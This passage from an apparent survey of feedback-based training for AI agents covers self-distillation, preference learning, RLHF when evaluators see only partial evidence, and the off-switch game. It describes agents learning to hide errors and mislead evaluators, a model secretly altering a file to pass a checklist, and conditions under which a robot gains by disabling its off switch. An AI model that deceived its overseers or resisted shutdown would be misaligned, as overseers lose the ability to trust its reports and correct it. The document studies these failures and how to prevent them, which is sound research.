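| Copying the stronger model's reasoning and actions, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| Self-distillation with a reward | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| π-Distill, across three settings | 40.7–44.1% | 29.7–31.1% |

Surprisingly, with π-Distill, the stronger model's actions alone helped more than a full record of its reasoning. Letting the model being trained produce its own reasoning probably helped, because it didn't have to imitate an unfamiliar style of thought. The advantage was weaker for a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model.

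### Why the student can't match the teacher

Like any agent that copies a better-informed teacher, the student can at best learn the teacher's average behaviour. Suppose a problem has two equally good first steps, factoring and substitution, and half of the reference solutions start with each. The teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever step its solution uses. The student cannot see the solution, so its best choice is 0.5 for each step. This leaves a divergence of 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, however capable the student is.

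Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, state this as an identity:

loss = KL(average teacher ‖ student) + I(token; solution | problem and text so far),

with each term averaged over the training data. The last term is mutual information, which measures how much the teacher's next token reveals about the solution. Training can reduce only the first term.

A remaining loss doesn't necessarily mean that the student is bad at the task. In this example, the student does just as well choosing either step at random. Feng and colleagues give a case with much worse consequences.

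Suppose a model has to write a string of ten digits, each 0 or 1, and the only correct strings are all zeros and all ones. The student picks every digit at random, so it succeeds with probability 2/2¹⁰ = 1/512, or about 0.2%. The teacher sees the student's whole attempt and writes that attempt's last digit ten times, so it always succeeds.

The student's earlier digits contain no information about its last one. Whatever the student has written so far, the teacher favours 1 at each position in half of the attempts and 0 in the other half. This averages to 50% for each digit, which the student already assigns, so distillation leaves the student unchanged and it still succeeds 0.2% of the time.

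The student could solve this task perfectly by choosing its first digit at random and repeating it. The teacher never demonstrates that rule, because it relies on the last digit. Reinforcement learning could find the rule, but slowly, since a group of eight random attempts contains a correct one only about 1.6% of the time.

The extra information in this proof is a digit from the student's own attempt, not an answer to the problem. But its lesson, that a teacher's success rate doesn't show how much a student can learn from it, still applies to teachers that have seen a solution. However, Feng and colleagues also prove that if the teacher's changes raise the student's chance of success on average, that average improvement carries over to the student. For example, if the teacher becomes more likely to check its arithmetic whichever solution it has seen, the student can learn to check its arithmetic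 too.

### How the answer leaks into training

Yang and colleagues argue that the remaining loss harms training. One training example pushes the student towards factoring and the next towards substitution. These pushes cancel on average, but they may not cancel in practice because each training step starts from where the last one ended. A large model can also lower its loss by memorising which solution belongs to which problem, but this doesn't help with new problems.

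A model trained by self-distillation began to refer to a "reference solution" that nobody had given it, and in one example it questioned its own calculation because its result didn't match the imaginary solution. These references became more common over 100 training steps. Accuracy peaked in the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The divergence between teacher and student soon levelled off in self-distillation, but it kept shrinking when the teacher was a larger model with no extra information.

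The identity alone doesn't prove that accuracy has to fall. If each problem always came with the same solution, a student with enough capacity could in principle work out that solution and match the teacher exactly. Yang and colleagues treat the solution as uncertain because the student cannot see it or reliably derive it. That is reasonable for hard problems, but the size of the gap then depends on the student's ability as well as the information it is given.

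### What students lose

A teacher that has read the solution has little need for words like "wait". If the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.1 at some point and the teacher gives it 0.01, the word gets a score of log(0.01/0.1) = −2.3, which is worse than the score for the arithmetic mistake. But a model often writes "wait" before it checks its work or tries another approach, and the student still needs to do that.

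Robert and Qader review several measurements of the damage. According to their review, Kim and colleagues found that a teacher with too much information expresses less uncertainty, that the student then does the same, and that the student's performance drops sharply on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Shen and colleagues traced this to the scores of individual tokens, which reward words that the solution already implies and penalise words that express deliberation.

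The largest loss reported in the review comes from Kaur and colleagues, who found that extra information lowered the accuracy of some reasoning models by up to 17%. This loss is relative, so a 17% drop would take a model from 60% accuracy to about 50%. The same information helped models that follow instructions without a long stage of reasoning. Showing the teacher a full solution gave the best results when the student had to answer briefly, but the effect reversed when the student could reason at length.

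Students can also lose variety. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that self-distillation made an 8-billion-parameter model slightly more reliable, raising its success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%. But the rate at which it solved a problem at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

Their explanation is that the teacher was shown a randomly chosen correct attempt, which usually used the most common method. A method that appears in only one of fifty correct attempts will seldom be shown to the teacher, so training does little to reinforce it. The trained model used fewer distinct approaches than a model trained with GRPO, even though its individual words were less predictable. Engineers who monitored only the randomness of its text would have missed this loss of variety.

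Hübotter and colleagues present shorter reasoning as a benefit. Their students' answers averaged less than a third the length of those from models trained with GRPO, and were more accurate. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times, repeated the same calculation and got the answer wrong. Some hesitation is useless, so we can't tell whether a student has lost a useful skill by counting words like "wait". We can judge that better by testing the student on unfamiliar problems, with plenty of room to reason and several attempts per problem.

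### What should the teacher see?

A student might calculate 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, but write 58 instead of 68 for the second product. The reference solution might use 17 × 25 − 17 = 425 − 17 = 408. A teacher that has read this solution may object to the student's very first step, although the student's method is just as good. A critique that keeps the student's working and changes only 58 to 68 would avoid this problem.

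Kara and Ersoy tested critiques of this kind, according to Robert and Qader. A separate model copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones in the student's style. Training with these critiques scored 5.3 points higher than training with the reference solution. The teacher changed its probabilities mainly at the mistakes when given the critique, but throughout the attempt, including at correct steps, when given the reference solution.

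The review also reports results for several other kinds of information:

| What the teacher sees | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 59.5% on a set of exam questions, against 63.0% with no extra information |
| Step-by-step hints | 71.3% on the same questions |
| First half of a worked solution | The student took over 20% fewer shortcuts that depended on the answer |
| Rubric listing what a good answer needs | The student kept its variety but became only slightly more accurate |

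The first two results come from a strong model teaching a weaker one, so they may not hold for self-distillation. In self-distillation, Kaur and colleagues found that the answer alone did little harm or good. None of the reviewed studies compared all these kinds of information on the same models and tests.

Hübotter and colleagues made a narrower comparison on programming questions. The first column shows how often the teacher could solve the problems before training, and the second shows how well the student did afterwards.

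| What the teacher sees | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Error message or test result | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct attempt by the same model | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's failed attempt in the instructions | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Adding the error message to the correct attempt didn't change the teacher's accuracy, but it made the student much better. As Feng and colleagues' proof implies, designers therefore can't choose what to show the teacher by checking which information lets it solve the most problems. Adding the failed attempt made things worse because the teacher then tended to repeat it.

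Penaloza and colleagues found that the best information to give the teacher also depends on the method. With self-distillation, the stronger model's complete actions usually worked best. With π-Distill, information that changed the model's behaviour less was often better, because the student could follow the teacher more easily. Some hints made the untrained teacher worse at the task, and it had to learn how to use them before they could help the student.

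Other results make it unclear how much the teacher's extra information matters. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), some teachers saw the correct answer and others saw a worked solution to an unrelated problem. Averaged over five models, the unrelated solution was more useful. It contained no evidence about the answer, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing the teacher what a careful solution looks like.

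*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports a similar puzzle for error messages. A 120-billion-parameter model trained to write code that was both correct and fast reached 26.3% when the teacher saw detailed results from running the code, and 30.4% when the teacher saw only the prompt. The runs with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6%, so the figures are imprecise, but the model did worse with feedback in all three pairs of runs. The tasks already gave the model a detailed reward, so the messages may have added little.

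### Using the teacher to assign credit

Yang and colleagues address this by using the teacher's probabilities only to set how much each token's probability changes, rather than as a target. The reward determines whether the tokens in an attempt become more or less likely. The attempt at 17 × 24 failed, so all of its tokens would become less likely, and the teacher's low probability for 58 would concentrate the change there. A phrase like "the reference solution says" would no longer become more likely just because the teacher would have written it.

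On five tests that combine images and text, this method had the best average accuracy of those compared, 4.7 points above the untrained model. After 200 steps, it already outperformed a model trained with GRPO for 400. The teacher can still introduce some bias. If a successful attempt contains "wait", the reward makes the word more likely, but a teacher that doesn't need it could make the increase very small.

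Hübotter and colleagues added GRPO's advantages to the teacher's. This helped a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which was an unreliable teacher, but slightly hurt one with 8 billion.

Another approach keeps the teacher's probabilities as the target but weakens the influence of the answer. AR-OPD, a method in Robert and Qader's review, uses one teacher that has read half the solution and another that has read all of it. It starts from the first teacher's probability and moves 60% of the way towards the second's. If the first gives "wait" a probability of 0.20 and the second gives it 0.05, the student's target is 0.20 + 0.6 × (0.05 − 0.20) = 0.11. Another method shows a teacher the answer without the problem. That teacher's preferences can't come from understanding the problem, so the method removes them from the target.

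Designers can also vary how much of the solution the teacher sees over time. In ATESD, a controller shows the teacher more when the student stops improving and less when the student is learning quickly. This added 1.0 to 2.3 points across three model sizes.

Feng and colleagues train the teacher itself, which sees the solution and the student's complete attempt. When the attempt was right, training keeps the teacher's probabilities close to the student's to avoid disturbing reasoning that already works. When the attempt was wrong, training rewards the teacher for reaching the right answer and penalizes it for straying far from what the student would write.

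Training the teacher and showing it the student's attempt raised the smallest Qwen3 model's average score from 42.8% with ordinary self-distillation to 48.4%. Showing the attempt to an untrained teacher added only 0.6 points, which agrees with Hübotter and colleagues' finding that an untrained teacher makes poor use of a failed attempt. Training the teacher without showing it the attempt added 0.1 points. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the full method gained only 0.8 points in a single run, and one of the three competition scores fell.

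### Learning from a user's next message

An agent can treat a person's reply in the same way as an error message. In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes one that includes n, and the user replies, "Don't include n." Given this reply, the teacher lowers the probability of the part of the code that makes the range include n and leaves most of the rest unchanged. Nobody has to write a corrected program or score the first one.

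If the message points out a real mistake, such as a crash on an empty list, the student should learn to avoid that mistake, because it could have found the problem from the original request. But "Don't include n" expresses a preference that wasn't in the request, and most people who ask for the numbers from 1 to n probably want n.

Suppose 10% of users want n left out. The teacher gives the version without n a probability of 0.9 after a complaint and 0.05 in other conversations. If training uses every conversation, the student's target for that version is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135, close to the true 10%. If training uses only conversations with complaints, the target is 0.9, and the model will disappoint most of the people who were satisfied before. Satisfied users often say nothing, so a designer who collects only informative replies could easily make this mistake.

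The booking program faces the same risk if one traveller answers its suggestion with "I never take connections". Training on her reply could teach the program to avoid connections for everyone. The risk is smaller if the program's input also includes her earlier messages and bookings, because it can then learn to connect the preference with that evidence. But it still won't learn from this teacher to ask about connections before making a suggestion. Hübotter and colleagues' experiments used test results and successful attempts, so they don't show how well the method works with real users' replies.

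### Does self-distillation make models forget?

An agent that keeps learning from its users must also keep its older skills, and researchers disagree about whether self-distillation helps. Hübotter and colleagues tested their programming models on general knowledge, writing and following instructions. All three training methods they compared lowered the average score slightly, and self-distillation lowered it least. The model averaged 43.5% before this training, 42.4% after self-distillation, 41.8% after GRPO, and 41.4% after imitating the teacher's written answers.

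Robert and Qader cite a paper that found the opposite when models learned a series of tasks. Self-distillation specialised quickly and then collapsed, while reinforcement learning with a simple reward retained more. Robert and Qader suggest that a score for every token moves a model further from its starting point than a single reward does, and they cite evidence that forgetting grows with that distance. This implies that self-distillation should cause more forgetting, but they acknowledge that Hübotter and colleagues' result contradicts this. Hübotter and colleagues trained on a single task rather than a series, so the two findings could both be right, but no experiment has yet shown that this explains the difference.

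Penaloza and colleagues trained models on retail customer service and tested them on seven unrelated sets of search questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning always made the models worse than before training. Self-distillation with a reward also clearly harmed the 4-billion-parameter model, but it improved the 8-billion-parameter one.

The benefits also depend on model size. Hübotter and colleagues' method beat GRPO by more on larger Qwen3 models but did worse than GRPO on an older 1.5-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues, however, had their biggest success with their smallest model. Most of the studies in Robert and Qader's review use Qwen models with at most a few billion parameters, and even random rewards can raise the Qwen family's test scores. Nearly all of the studies were preprints less than six months old. Some of the collapses they describe appeared only after several hundred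 training steps, so a study that stops after 100 could miss them.

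## What if the provider knows less than the agent supposes?

An agent that overestimates what its provider knows can mistake her ignorance for a preference. Suppose the traveller books a 6 a.m. flight. She may not know yet how much she hates getting up at three. She may wrongly believe that the later flight is usually delayed, or she may have misread the departure time. A booking program that assumes she knew all the relevant facts will infer that she likes early flights.

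Assuming a lower β wouldn't solve the problem, because it allows only for random mistakes, and someone with a false belief makes the same mistake every time.

### Preferences that are not settled yet

In an assistance game, the human knows θ from the start. One objection is that a real person may have no complete θ to know. She has clear preferences in the situations she is used to imagining, and when she says what she wants, she simplifies it to suit the situation she has in mind. Someone would still have to construct θ from these pieces, which she has never done.

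How much an agent should trust a provider's answers depends on what she knows. Suppose a program asks a traveller whether price matters most to her, then asks whether she is sure, and she says yes both times. If she knows θ and each answer is independently right 90% of the time, the two answers multiply the odds that price matters most by 9 × 9 = 81. But if she was picturing an ordinary trip both times, the second answer adds almost no evidence. A program that trusts both answers might book a 31-hour journey with three connections to save her $12. A more cautious program would describe that journey and ask whether she would take it.

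On ordinary trips, the two programs would book the same flights, so the assumption that she knows θ is often harmless. It matters most when an agent can find options the person never considered. One difficulty with the cautious program is that it needs a rule for combining conflicting answers. Her answers may also depend on how and when it asks, in which case the designer's choice of questions partly determines her "true" preferences.

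An easier case is someone with fixed tastes who has to discover them by experience. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) points out that this may be true even of users of recommendation systems, whom designers usually treat as experts on their own tastes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied how an agent could help such a person.

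In the flight example, the traveller chooses among several airlines, each with an unknown chance of giving her a good trip. Before each trip she requests an airline, and the program books either that one or another. She finds out how good the trip was, but the program receives only her requests.

If she already knew the best airline and requested it more often than any other, the program could book her most frequent request. Chan and colleagues prove that its expected total loss would then stay below a fixed limit, however many trips she took. The same program can fail badly if she is still learning. Suppose her usual airline gives her a good trip 60% of the time and a new one would give her one 80% of the time. She tries the new one, has a bad trip and goes back to her usual airline. The program keeps booking what she requests, so she never discovers her mistake. With these numbers, this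 happens at least one time in five.

A program that knew she was learning would book the new airline a few more times. Chan and colleagues prove that this can work under the fairly weak condition that she most often requests the airline with the best record so far. The program keeps retrying every airline, but less and less often, and otherwise books her most frequent request. Its average loss per trip then shrinks to zero.

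### What it costs to model a learner

To help someone who is learning, a program needs a model of how they learn. Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people who made 50 choices among four options, each paying 0 or 1. The table shows how much the program's help changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person chose | Program with the right model | Program that assumed she already knew | Worst result with a wrong model of learning |
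|---|---|---|---|
| Usually the option with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 | −2.20 |
| The same option after a success, another after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 | −2.21 |
| Each option as often as it seemed likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 | −1.53 |
| Options that might turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 | −1.19 |
| A near-optimal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

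With the right model, the program helped all four imperfect learners. The near-optimal learner needed little help, and the program's own small errors made her slightly worse off. When the program assumed that people already knew what they liked, it did harm in four cases out of five. But a wrong model of learning could also do harm, so a designer can't fix the problem just by assuming that people learn in some way.

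Some wrong models were safer than others. A program trained to help the first kind of learner also helped the other three imperfect ones, though usually by less than a program with the right model. Chan and colleagues used no human participants, so their results don't show which of these strategies is closest to what people do.

The second learner in the table gained the most from help, although her strategy is poor when she acts alone because she abandons even the best option after a single failure. The program can tell from her requests whether her last choice succeeded, since she repeats a choice only if it did, and it can then do the planning for her. With its help, she scored 3.5 points below what always choosing the best option would have earned, close to the near-optimal learner's shortfall of 3.2 points when acting alone. Across a wider set of simulated learners, those whose choices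 revealed more about the best option also did better with help.

In a variant where the program could either choose for the person or let her choose, it learned to try all the options first so that she could form an opinion of each. It then let her choose, observed what she picked, and picked that option itself for the remaining rounds.

All of this assumes that her tastes stay the same while she discovers them. It also assumes that the designer can find out how people learn, which is hard to do from their choices alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that an agent can't infer both what a person wants and how she makes decisions without further assumptions. If a traveller keeps booking slow flights, her bookings fit equally well with her liking slow flights and choosing well, or hating them and choosing very badly. Each additional kind of mistake that a model allows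 for therefore gives the agent another way to treat her real preferences as mistakes.

### A different picture of the world

A feedback provider with stable preferences can still mislead an agent if she is wrong about how the world works. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in five steps along a cliff edge or in nine steps by an inland path. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The ground is dry and the robot can't slip, but its owner thinks the edge is icy and the robot has a one-in-three chance of falling, so she tells it to take the inland path.

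If a fall is as bad as F extra steps, she expects the short path to be as bad as 5 + F/3 steps. This is more than 9 if F is above 12, so her choice is sensible and shows that she considers a fall worse than 12 extra steps.

A robot that assumes she knows the ground is dry will miss this. It will calculate that she wasted four steps, which has a probability of only 1.8% under the noisily rational formula with β = 1. If she keeps doing it, the robot will try to explain it by her preferences, for example that she likes long walks. It may then take detours where there is no danger. It will also have learned nothing about how much she minds falling, which it needs to know when the ground really is icy.

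In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (IJCAI 2026), Shaheen, West and Zhang tested whether people's feedback depends on such beliefs. In their experiment, 211 people helped plan routes for a cartoon elf on maps full of holes. The goal was always to reach a cookie without falling in.

The researchers first showed each participant maps that looked either grassy or icy. They then told a random half of the participants that the ground was stable and the other half that it was slippery near the holes. Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge. They then gave three kinds of feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that stopped the elf and made it plan again. Participants never saw the elf move, so they couldn't learn from the result.

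The researchers measured how much more closely each person's feedback matched the best routes for slippery ground than those for stable ground. On the grassy maps, people who had read the warning rated a slip 1.33 standard deviations more likely, and their feedback shifted about 1.07 standard deviations towards the routes for slippery ground. In the researchers' statistical model, the change in ratings accounted for 0.59 standard deviations of this shift. On the icy maps, it accounted for 0.33 of a total shift of about 0.99.

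The warning therefore affected feedback in some way that the ratings didn't capture, even though the goal stayed the same. A single question about slipping may be a poor measure of what people believed. Some participants may also have taken the warning as a hint about which routes the researchers wanted, although it only described the ground.

Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, though a study of this size could have missed a small one. Asking for corrections instead of comparisons is therefore unlikely to avoid the problem. Nearly all the participants came from one university, and the instructions were much blunter than most real misunderstandings. The researchers also didn't train an agent on the feedback, so they haven't measured how much harm the misreading would do.

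People may also be wrong about the agent itself. Shaheen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sylee Dandekar and colleagues, who found that people's comparisons depend on what they believe the agent can do. An owner who thinks her robot is clumsy might send it the long way even if she knows the ground is dry.

An agent can try to estimate the provider's beliefs and preferences together. Ze Gong and Yu Zhang did this in 2020, and showed that an agent that ignores mistaken beliefs can infer the opposite of what someone wants. But the same choice can fit more than one explanation. If a robot's owner chooses a long route, she may be afraid of ice or she may love walking. The robot could find out which by asking her how likely she thinks a fall is, or by telling her that the ground is dry and seeing whether she changes her mind.

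Letting the provider watch the robot may not be enough. If she is afraid of the edge, she may never let the robot near it, and then she won't see that it is safe.

### Rewarding what the evaluator thinks happened

An evaluator can know what she wants and how the world works and still not see what the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF teaches an agent in this situation. Suppose that the agent produces a sequence of events s with a true value of G(s), and that the evaluator sees only some evidence of it, o. She considers everything that might have happened, s′, and gives each possibility a probability B(s′ | o). Her score for what she sees is

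G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′).

She then compares attempts according to the noisily rational formula, using these scores instead of the true values. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. If the same events always produce the same evidence, RLHF learns G_obs, up to a constant, even with unlimited comparisons, and trains the agent to maximise it.

Suppose an agent has to install some software, and the evaluator reads only the log. A working installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0. The installer prints an error if it fails and nothing if it succeeds. The agent can suppress the error, which makes a failure worth −1 because nobody knows to fix it.

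When the log shows nothing about the installation, the evaluator believes there is a 90% chance that it succeeded, which is worth 10, and a 10% chance that the agent never tried, which is worth 0. She therefore gives the log a score of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A hidden failure scores 9 and a visible one scores 0, even though the hidden failure is worth less.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. The agent could also produce a detailed report that proves a success, but reading it lowers the evaluator's payoff by 2. The table shows the average results, including those for a sceptical evaluator who believes only 30% of silent logs come from successful installations.

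| What the agent does | True value | Trusting evaluator's score | Sceptical evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 4.5 | 9 | 3 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Tries, shows any error and proves any success | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best policy is to attempt the task and show any error, but neither evaluator's feedback would teach it. The agent learns to hide errors or not try under the trusting evaluator, and to write reports the evaluator would rather not read under the sceptical one. An intermediate level of trust wouldn't help, because hiding errors always leaves a log with no visible errors, while showing them leaves such a log only half the time, so hiding scores twice as much.

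### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the best one. They measure how much the evaluator overestimates and underestimates each attempt, then average each kind of error separately.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if it scores higher than the best policy and the evaluator overestimates it more. In the example, the trusting evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by 9 − (−1) = 10. Hidden failures happen half the time, so the average overestimate is 5, compared with 0 for the best policy.

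A policy shows overjustification if its true value is lower than the best policy's but the evaluator underestimates it less. The sceptical evaluator gives a silent success 3 when it is worth 10, so she underestimates the best policy by 3.5 on average. The detailed reports reduce this error to 0, but they reduce the true value from 5 to 4. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

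They prove that if RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these failures. The reason is that, on average,

score = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

The trained policy has a higher score than the best policy but a lower true value. The evaluator must therefore overestimate the trained policy more than the best policy, or underestimate it less.

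This definition of deception doesn't require the agent to intend anything. The agent in the example might not know that anyone reads the log. Training makes it hide errors because attempts with hidden errors got better scores.

An earlier version of the paper gives an exact condition for when an agent benefits from hiding a failure. In its main example, a successful installation prints a message, so a silent log means that the agent either stopped early or hid a failure. A visible failure is worth 5 less than stopping early, and a hidden one is worth a further r less. If the evaluator suspects a hidden failure with probability p, she values a silent log at p(5 + r) less than stopping early. The agent therefore benefits from hiding a failure if p is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, it benefits unless she is more than 83% sure that it hid a failure.

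Suspicion on that scale also causes a problem. If the installation is unlikely to work, the agent should stop early, but a very suspicious evaluator sees this as a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues show that the agent then learns to attempt the installation anyway, with the errors visible.

The problem would disappear if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved. If the agent hid every error, she would know that a silent log means success only half the time, so she would score it at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5. An agent that shows its errors would score 5. But training keeps changing the agent's behaviour, so her beliefs would have to change with it.

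### Can an agent allow for what the evaluator believes?

If the agent knew what the evaluator believed, it could interpret her feedback correctly. It would take a 9 for a silent log as a sign that she values a successful installation, not a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues tested this idea on four simulated cases with small installation tasks like these. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the evaluator's actual beliefs found it in three cases. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy.

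Feedback can be ambiguous even if the agent knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Suppose she sees the same evidence after two different events and considers them equally likely. If one were worth 2 more to her and the other 2 less, the changes would cancel out and her score would stay the same. Her feedback can reveal how she values each event only if some other evidence makes her consider one more likely than the other. In the paper's main example, a successful installation prints the same message whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so her feedback can't show how much she would mind the agent doing this. The agent may therefore go on hiding errors.

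The method also requires the designer to specify a probability for every possible sequence of events after every possible piece of evidence. Nobody could do this for an agent that browses the web for an hour, and people don't think this way. The probabilities also differ from person to person, though Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that correct beliefs would have left no ambiguity.

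*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling the evaluator's beliefs about a few important features. Its example is a simulated robot hand from 2017 that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped between the ball and the camera, and evaluators who thought it was holding the ball gave it positive feedback.

Suppose an evaluator gives a score of 10 to a clip in which the hand only appears to grasp the ball. A system that accounts for her belief that the hand had grasped the ball can assign the 10 to grasping. When it later scores the same clip based on what actually happened, it gives the clip a 0 because the hand hasn't grasped anything.

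This can work even if the evaluator misjudges some clips, as long as her beliefs vary enough from clip to clip. If she always believes that a grasped ball is also undamaged, her scores can't show how much she cares about damage. She has to notice each thing she cares about at least some of the time.

Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to avoid listing the features by hand. One model would read the full record of what the agent did. Another would read only what the evaluator saw and represent it as she would understand it. Engineers would find the weights that best predict her scores from the second model's internal representation, then apply those weights to the first model's representation.

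The two representations must encode features in the same way, and a linear formula must be able to translate them into the evaluator's own concepts. There is some evidence that AI models represent many human concepts in this way. The first model must also be capable enough to recognise what the evaluator missed.

The hardest part is making the second model misunderstand things as the evaluator would. Engineers could tell it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of the first model. But a model told to imitate someone may change what it writes without changing how it represents the facts internally. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and their paper contains no experiments.

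The problem is much simpler when the evaluator lacks information but would understand it if she had it, because engineers can then train the reward model on only what she saw. In the installation example, a reward model trained on the full record learns that hidden failures deserve a 9. If it is trained on only the silent log, it may instead learn that she likes successful installations, and could then recognise a hidden failure as a failure when later given the full record. Whether real reward models would generalise this way is an open question.

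### When the agent knows more than its evaluator

The evaluator of the installation could have understood the missing error message if she had seen it. As agents become more capable, evaluators may see everything and still be unable to judge it. Suppose someone asks an agent for an original picture, and it makes a slightly altered copy of an existing one. The agent needed only that one picture, but the evaluator would have to compare the result with every picture in the world to be sure it is original. Even an evaluator cleverer than the agent might miss the copy, because she knows less about how the agent made it.

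Experimental evidence suggests that agents can learn to exploit gaps in a feedback provider's knowledge. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Alex Cloud and colleagues in which a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad). The agent learned to approach the ghost. In another 2024 study, by Carson Denison and colleagues, a language model secretly altered a file, so the simulated evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist.

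The most direct evidence comes from tests with people by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in 2024. Their models misled evaluators who lacked the time or expertise to check answers to questions and programming tasks, causing them to overestimate how well the models performed. This is better evidence of how serious the problem is than the simulations, because nobody designed the evaluators' blind spots. It also suggests that showing people the complete answer isn't enough.

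A designer could pay for careful checks on some of the agent's work. In the example with the trusting evaluator, suppose that a check reveals everything and that the evaluator checks a fraction c of attempts at random. A hidden failure then scores

9(1 − c) − c = 9 − 10c

on average. This is still above 0, the score for a visible failure, unless she checks more than 90% of attempts.

Checks are much more efficient if engineers train the reward model only on the attempts that the evaluator checked. The model will then learn that a hidden failure is worth −1, even if she checks only 5% of attempts, but it will have far fewer examples to learn from. Lang and colleagues point to work on how best to combine a few judgements that take a lot of effort with many that take little.

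A reference answer can reduce the work each check takes. An evaluator who knows what the installed software should print can run it and compare the results, whatever the log contains. But this tests only what the reference covers, so the software might print the right result and still have a serious security flaw. A reference can also make a good but different answer look wrong, as in self-distillation, and a problem that no human can solve may have no reference.

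Hindsight can help without a reference. If the evaluator waits a week before giving her score, she may find out that the software doesn't work. The formula is the same as for checks, with c as the chance that she discovers a hidden failure before scoring. If c is 95%, a hidden failure scores −0.5, and the agent no longer gains by hiding it.

But waiting slows down training, and some failures stay hidden, such as a cheaper flight the program missed. A traveller who judges by the outcome may also penalise the program for a storm it couldn't have predicted.

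The evaluator could also ask the agent what happened, since it often has the information she lacks. But an agent trained to get high scores has a reason to leave out anything that would lower them. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge", and Lang and colleagues describe it as unsolved. Showing the evaluator how the agent reached its result can help in simple cases. For example, a record of what the agent looked at while drawing would reveal that it had copied a picture, unless it had memorised the picture during training.

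Another approach is to have a second model argue against the agent. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The opponent earns its reward by exposing faults, so it has no incentive to protect the agent. It can also make faults easier to check. The evaluator can't compare the picture with every other picture, but she can easily compare it with the original once the opponent shows it to her.

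This works only if the opponent can find the fault and the evaluator can understand the evidence. An opponent rewarded for winning might also persuade her that a working installation is broken. The agent could then learn to defend every success with a long report, the same overjustification that the sceptical evaluator's feedback produced.

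## Does an agent that is unsure of the preferences accept correction?

Finding a fault in an agent's plan is useful only if the agent then lets people stop it. An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them, because their decision to stop it is evidence that the plan was bad. This reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident about what people want, and it disappears if the agent expects people to judge the plan less accurately than it would.

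### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this incentive as a two-move game. A robot is considering an action, and only the human knows what it is worth to her. The robot can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to get the best result for her.

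Suppose the booking program can swap the traveller's ticket for a non-refundable one. It assigns a 60% chance to the swap being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Swapping at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops every bad swap. The gain of 4 is the expected loss she prevents.

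Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. As with asking a question, free information can't make the robot's best decision worse on average.

But her decision has to depend on what the action is worth. If lightning struck the switch half the time, leaving it exposed would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

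People are somewhere between a perfect judge and lightning. Say the traveller makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε,

which is more than 2 only while ε is below 0.4. If p is the program's confidence that the swap is good, waiting is worth 10(p − ε) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). When p is above one half, waiting is therefore better only if ε < 1 − p. In other words, she has to be wrong less often than the program would be.

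| Program's confidence | Acting | Waiting, if she never errs | Waiting, if she errs 5% of the time | Waiting is better if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

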